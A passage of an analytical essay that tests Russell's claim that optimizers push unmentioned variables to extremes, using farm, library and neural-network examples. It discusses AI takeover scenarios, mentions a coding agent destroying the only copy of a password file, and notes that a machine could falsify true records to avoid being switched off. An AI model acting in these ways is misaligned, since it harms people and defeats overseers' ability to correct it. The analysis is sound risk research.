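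| *But why would the AI kill us?* | Life on Earth | Destroyed | Named: energy, sunlight, rivalry | No |
| Clearer Thinking | People's lives | Lost as a side effect | Named: the world's resources | No |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | People's lives | Unlikely to matter to the AI | Implied: better uses for what people consume | No |

(The entry for *But why would the AI kill us?* may look odd, since an Earth with no life is an extreme outcome. But the argument doesn't need the variables that keep people alive to reach their limits. If the AI enclosed the sun, people would freeze long before the Earth was as cold as it could get.)

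Russell's 2014 comment is the only one of the eight that claims an extreme value without offering any coupling. *Human Compatible* comes close, because its general statement omits the coupling and one of its examples isn't extreme. Only Neth's conclusion depends on the extreme value, and he relies on a theorem that establishes it.

These are eight well-known or closely related works, not a random sample, and they aren't independent, since Russell wrote two and Soares wrote or co-wrote the content of three. The count therefore can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is in the literature on AI risk. It is also weak evidence about informal discussion, where people repeat Russell's sentence without his examples. *AGI is likely to be cautious* reports that people who work on AI safety often repeat the idea.

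### Whether uncertainty would keep an optimizer from extremes

That poster thinks the sentence is probably false in the real world, because ignored variables are likely to become extreme only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly. An AI that maximizes paperclips will still not know a great deal. Unknown physics could ruin its plan, or a hostile civilization might notice its use of power and destroy it. The poster expects many intelligent agents to gather knowledge first and to be wary of irreversibly pushing variables to extremes.

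In this thread, a commenter appealed to optimization theory, and the poster looked for the claim in a textbook but didn't find it. Both were partly wrong. The claim holds for the wetland in a dry year but not for the paint, so a textbook has no reason to state it in Russell's general form. The poster conceded too much by accepting that it was "indeed true in the classic optimisation domain" and arguing only that the real world is different.

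Uncertainty can protect an ignored variable, as in the farm example. In a year with 50 units of water, moving the wetland's last 5 units to the crops adds 125 to revenue. Suppose drying out the wetland would permanently wipe out its bees, and the manager sees a 20% chance that they will prove to be worth 1,000 to the farm. The expected loss of 200 exceeds the gain of 125, so the manager leaves the water in the wetland. But if a study next year shows that the bees are worthless to the farm, the manager will move the water then, and the wetland will dry out. The poster accepts that caution may only delay the AI's rampage, writing that it "will come eventually".

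Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. In a year with 100 units of water, the crops used 60, and the manager had no reason to keep the other 40 from the wetland. Now suppose the manager can store water for free, and there is a 10% chance that next year will bring only 10 units. Storing all 40 would give the crops 50 units in that dry year, and extra water would still be worth 20 per unit. Each stored unit is therefore worth at least 2 on average, so the manager stores all 40 as a precaution and the wetland gets nothing.

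The commenter asked whether the search for information might itself drive variables to extremes. Another suggested that an AI worried about distant threats could use a good part of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. So a cautious agent favours whatever values it expects to need, which aren't always moderate, and it doesn't protect a variable it knows to be irrelevant.

In a longer reply, the poster shifted the argument to reversibility. Textbook methods assume that an optimizer can set its variables to any permitted value at any time, but many real changes are permanent. If a black hole swallowed the Earth, no later decision could bring it back. An agent that understood this would build a model of the world instead of testing its options directly. The poster suspects that extreme values are harder to undo than moderate ones, but calls the question of extremes "a bit of a red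 herring".

For judging harm, reversibility is indeed the more useful idea, as the coding agent's deletion of the only copy of a password file showed. It doesn't rule out extremes, however. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can't jump to any state it likes either, and the omitted attributes still reach their minimum if it settles at an optimum. (Their model does leave out uncertainty and assumes that the robot never gets stuck.)

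Whether an action is reversible also depends on what the agent might want back. The poster suggests that an AI could store everyone's DNA, so eliminating humanity wouldn't necessarily be irreversible from its point of view. The AI would keep its options open even though everyone alive had died. Competition could remove even this caution. One commenter expects cautious AIs to lose to a reckless one unless they can defend everyone against it, which resembles Christiano's worry about conflicts in which a few days matter.

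### Why the weights of a neural network are not a counterexample

Neural networks might seem to refute Russell directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and nobody specifies what value any of them should have. Yet most of them don't grow to extreme values. In one standard theoretical limit, where the layers of the network become infinitely wide, the average change in a parameter during training goes to zero. (Some parameters that rescale the signals inside a network are exceptions and can grow into the hundreds.)

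But the parameters determine the network's output, so the training objective depends on them. Russell's claim is about features of the world that the objective leaves out, such as the temperature of an office. A parameter that had no effect on the objective would keep its starting value under a plain gradient method, as the paint did.

Small changes in parameters can also produce large changes in behaviour. Suppose raising any one parameter by 1 would raise a network's output by 0.001. Raising each of a million parameters by 0.001 would then raise the output by 1. A network could therefore learn to do something drastic to the world while every parameter stayed close to its initial value.

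A different objection based on neural networks is harder to answer. Training a network to achieve low error doesn't necessarily produce one that tries to achieve it. The language model GPT-3 was trained extensively to predict text, but it wouldn't choose the most predictable text if it could select its own training material. People don't spend their lives in dark rooms either, although a dark room is very easy to predict and their brains learn partly by reducing prediction errors.

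This matters because the exchange argument applies to a system that keeps looking for trades that raise the objective. If training produces a system that doesn't do this, we can infer much less from what the training objective omits about how the system will treat the rest of the world. The farm's arithmetic is still correct, but the objection is a reason not to assume it applies to every trained model.

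### Letting the unmentioned variables vary at random

One proposed remedy is to stop maximizing. Designers write down the constraints they know about, let everything else vary at random, and draw plans until one looks satisfactory. This is appealing because a maximizer discards all the considerations people failed to write down, while nothing about drawing plans at random favors sacrificing them.

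On the farm, this works for the wetland at first. With 50 units of water and all permitted divisions equally likely, the wetland gets 16.7 units on average, but average revenue is only about 1,580, compared with the maximum of 3,500. If the manager rejects every plan that earns less than 3,000, the wetland's average falls to 4.8 units. It falls to 1.4 at a minimum of 3,400, and to 0.2 at 3,490. As the minimum rises, the wetland's average approaches what a maximizer would give it.

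Randomizing an uncoupled variable can be worse than leaving it to a maximizer. A maximizer whose objective doesn't depend on the thermostat might never touch it, but a method that redraws every unmentioned variable makes the office too hot or too cold 80% of the time. Randomizing removes the push towards an extreme, but it doesn't favor the values people want. Similarly, picking at random among all the charities that work on blindness would be a poor way to reduce the harm it does.

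People could inspect the plans and reject the bad ones. If 20 variables are each acceptable over 90% of their range, about one random plan in eight is acceptable in every respect, so the search would be short. But the inspectors would have to recognize all 20 problems, and if they could do that, they could also have picked out the acceptable drafts from a maximizer that left those variables alone.

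### How far a charitable reading can go

Russell's sentence is easier to defend if "often" refers to things people value and the optimizer is both powerful and hard to satisfy. Food, homes, forests and people use matter, energy and space, and almost everything people do takes time. An optimizer that can always use more of these has a reason to take them from whatever its objective omits. Coupling between the objective and the omitted variables would then be so common that Russell could reasonably leave it unstated, particularly in a short comment for a general audience. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that some of the other participants in that discussion had misunderstood the standard case for AI as an existential risk.

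Neth's use of the sentence supports this reading, as does Russell's later argument that machines would acquire resources without limit. The argument is weakest for things people value that use very few resources.

Suppose the only surviving dictionary of a dead language takes up one gigabyte in a data centre that holds a billion gigabytes. Deleting it would free a billionth of the storage. An exact maximizer that could always use more storage would delete it, but an optimizer that stopped within a millionth of the best result would not need to. So the charitable reading still applies to the dictionary, but only if the optimizer is extraordinarily thorough and gives the dictionary almost no weight.

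Other things people value take no additional resources, because they depend on how something is arranged, not on how much of it there is. A true sentence takes no more ink than a false one of the same length, and a fair prize draw can use exactly the same resources as a rigged one. Scarcity therefore gives an optimizer no reason to replace the true sentence or rig the draw, no matter how powerful the optimizer is or how many resources its objective calls for.

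A machine might have reasons other than paper use to falsify a record. Russell points out that a machine can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so a true sentence that would lead people to switch it off is an obstacle to its objective, but a true sentence about last year's rainfall probably isn't. Whether the machine has such a reason depends on what the record contains, which we can't learn from the amount of paper the record uses.

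An arrangement also lasts only as long as the material that carries it. Demolishing the pump house destroys its colour, and if the optimizer pulps the paper, it destroys every sentence on it, true or false. People could lose a great deal this way, even though the optimizer was after the paper and nothing pushed the sentences towards falsehood.

The charitable reading therefore works much better for amounts than for arrangements, and whether "often" is right depends on what one counts. In a library with 10,000 books, removing books frees space for other uses of the building, while rearranging them on the shelves frees none. If one counts variables, the push towards an extreme looks rare, because it affects the number of books but not their 10,000 positions. Someone who cares mainly about whether the library still has any books could fairly call it common.

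Russell could also have meant "extreme" more loosely, as far outside the usual range. Losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen would then be extreme, and so would an office at 33 degrees. But a value drawn at random from a wide range would usually be extreme too, so the word would no longer distinguish variables that the optimizer pushes from variables that don't affect its objective.
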